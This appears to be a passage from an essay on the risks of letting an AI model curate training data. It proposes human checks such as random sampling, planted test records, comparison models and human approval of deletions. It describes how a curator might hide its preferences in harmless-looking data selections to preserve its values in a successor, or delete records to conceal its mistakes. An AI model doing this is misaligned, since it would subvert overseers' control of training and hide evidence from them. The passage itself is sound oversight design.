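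An AI curator could also pass on its preferences. Most experiments on subliminal learning used text that the teacher model had written, but in the method that Feng and colleagues reproduced, a model can pass on a liking for owls just by choosing which existing records to keep. This can happen without any deliberate plan, but a model that did want to preserve its values would have an obvious opportunity if it chose its successor's training data. It might be able to do so without admitting any record that a reviewer would reject. The owl experiments don't show that any model in use has done this.

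A company can reduce these risks by using a curator from a different model family, since the hidden transfer is strongest between models that start with the same weights. This also makes shared mistakes less likely, though many models learn from the same web text and from one another's output. The curator also shouldn't grade the resulting model. Kuppili Venkata and colleagues made a similar point when they called automated machine learning without expert evaluation "marking its own homework".

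People also need to check the curator's decisions without its help. They should draw a random sample of accepted and rejected records themselves, and judge it before seeing the curator's verdicts. They could also test the curator as they would human reviewers, by mixing records they already know to be harmful into the data it reviews. Neither check would reveal a preference hidden in harmless-looking data, so the company would still need to train a comparison model on a random selection from the same stream and look for differences in behaviour.

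This suggests giving an AI curator more freedom to refuse data than to admit it. The curator could hold back a suspicious batch at any hour, as long as the company stored the batch and a person later reviewed a sample. People would still approve each new data stream, the rules for scoring it and its share of the training mixture. They would also approve any permanent deletion, because otherwise the curator could erase evidence of its own mistakes by deleting records it had wrongly rejected.
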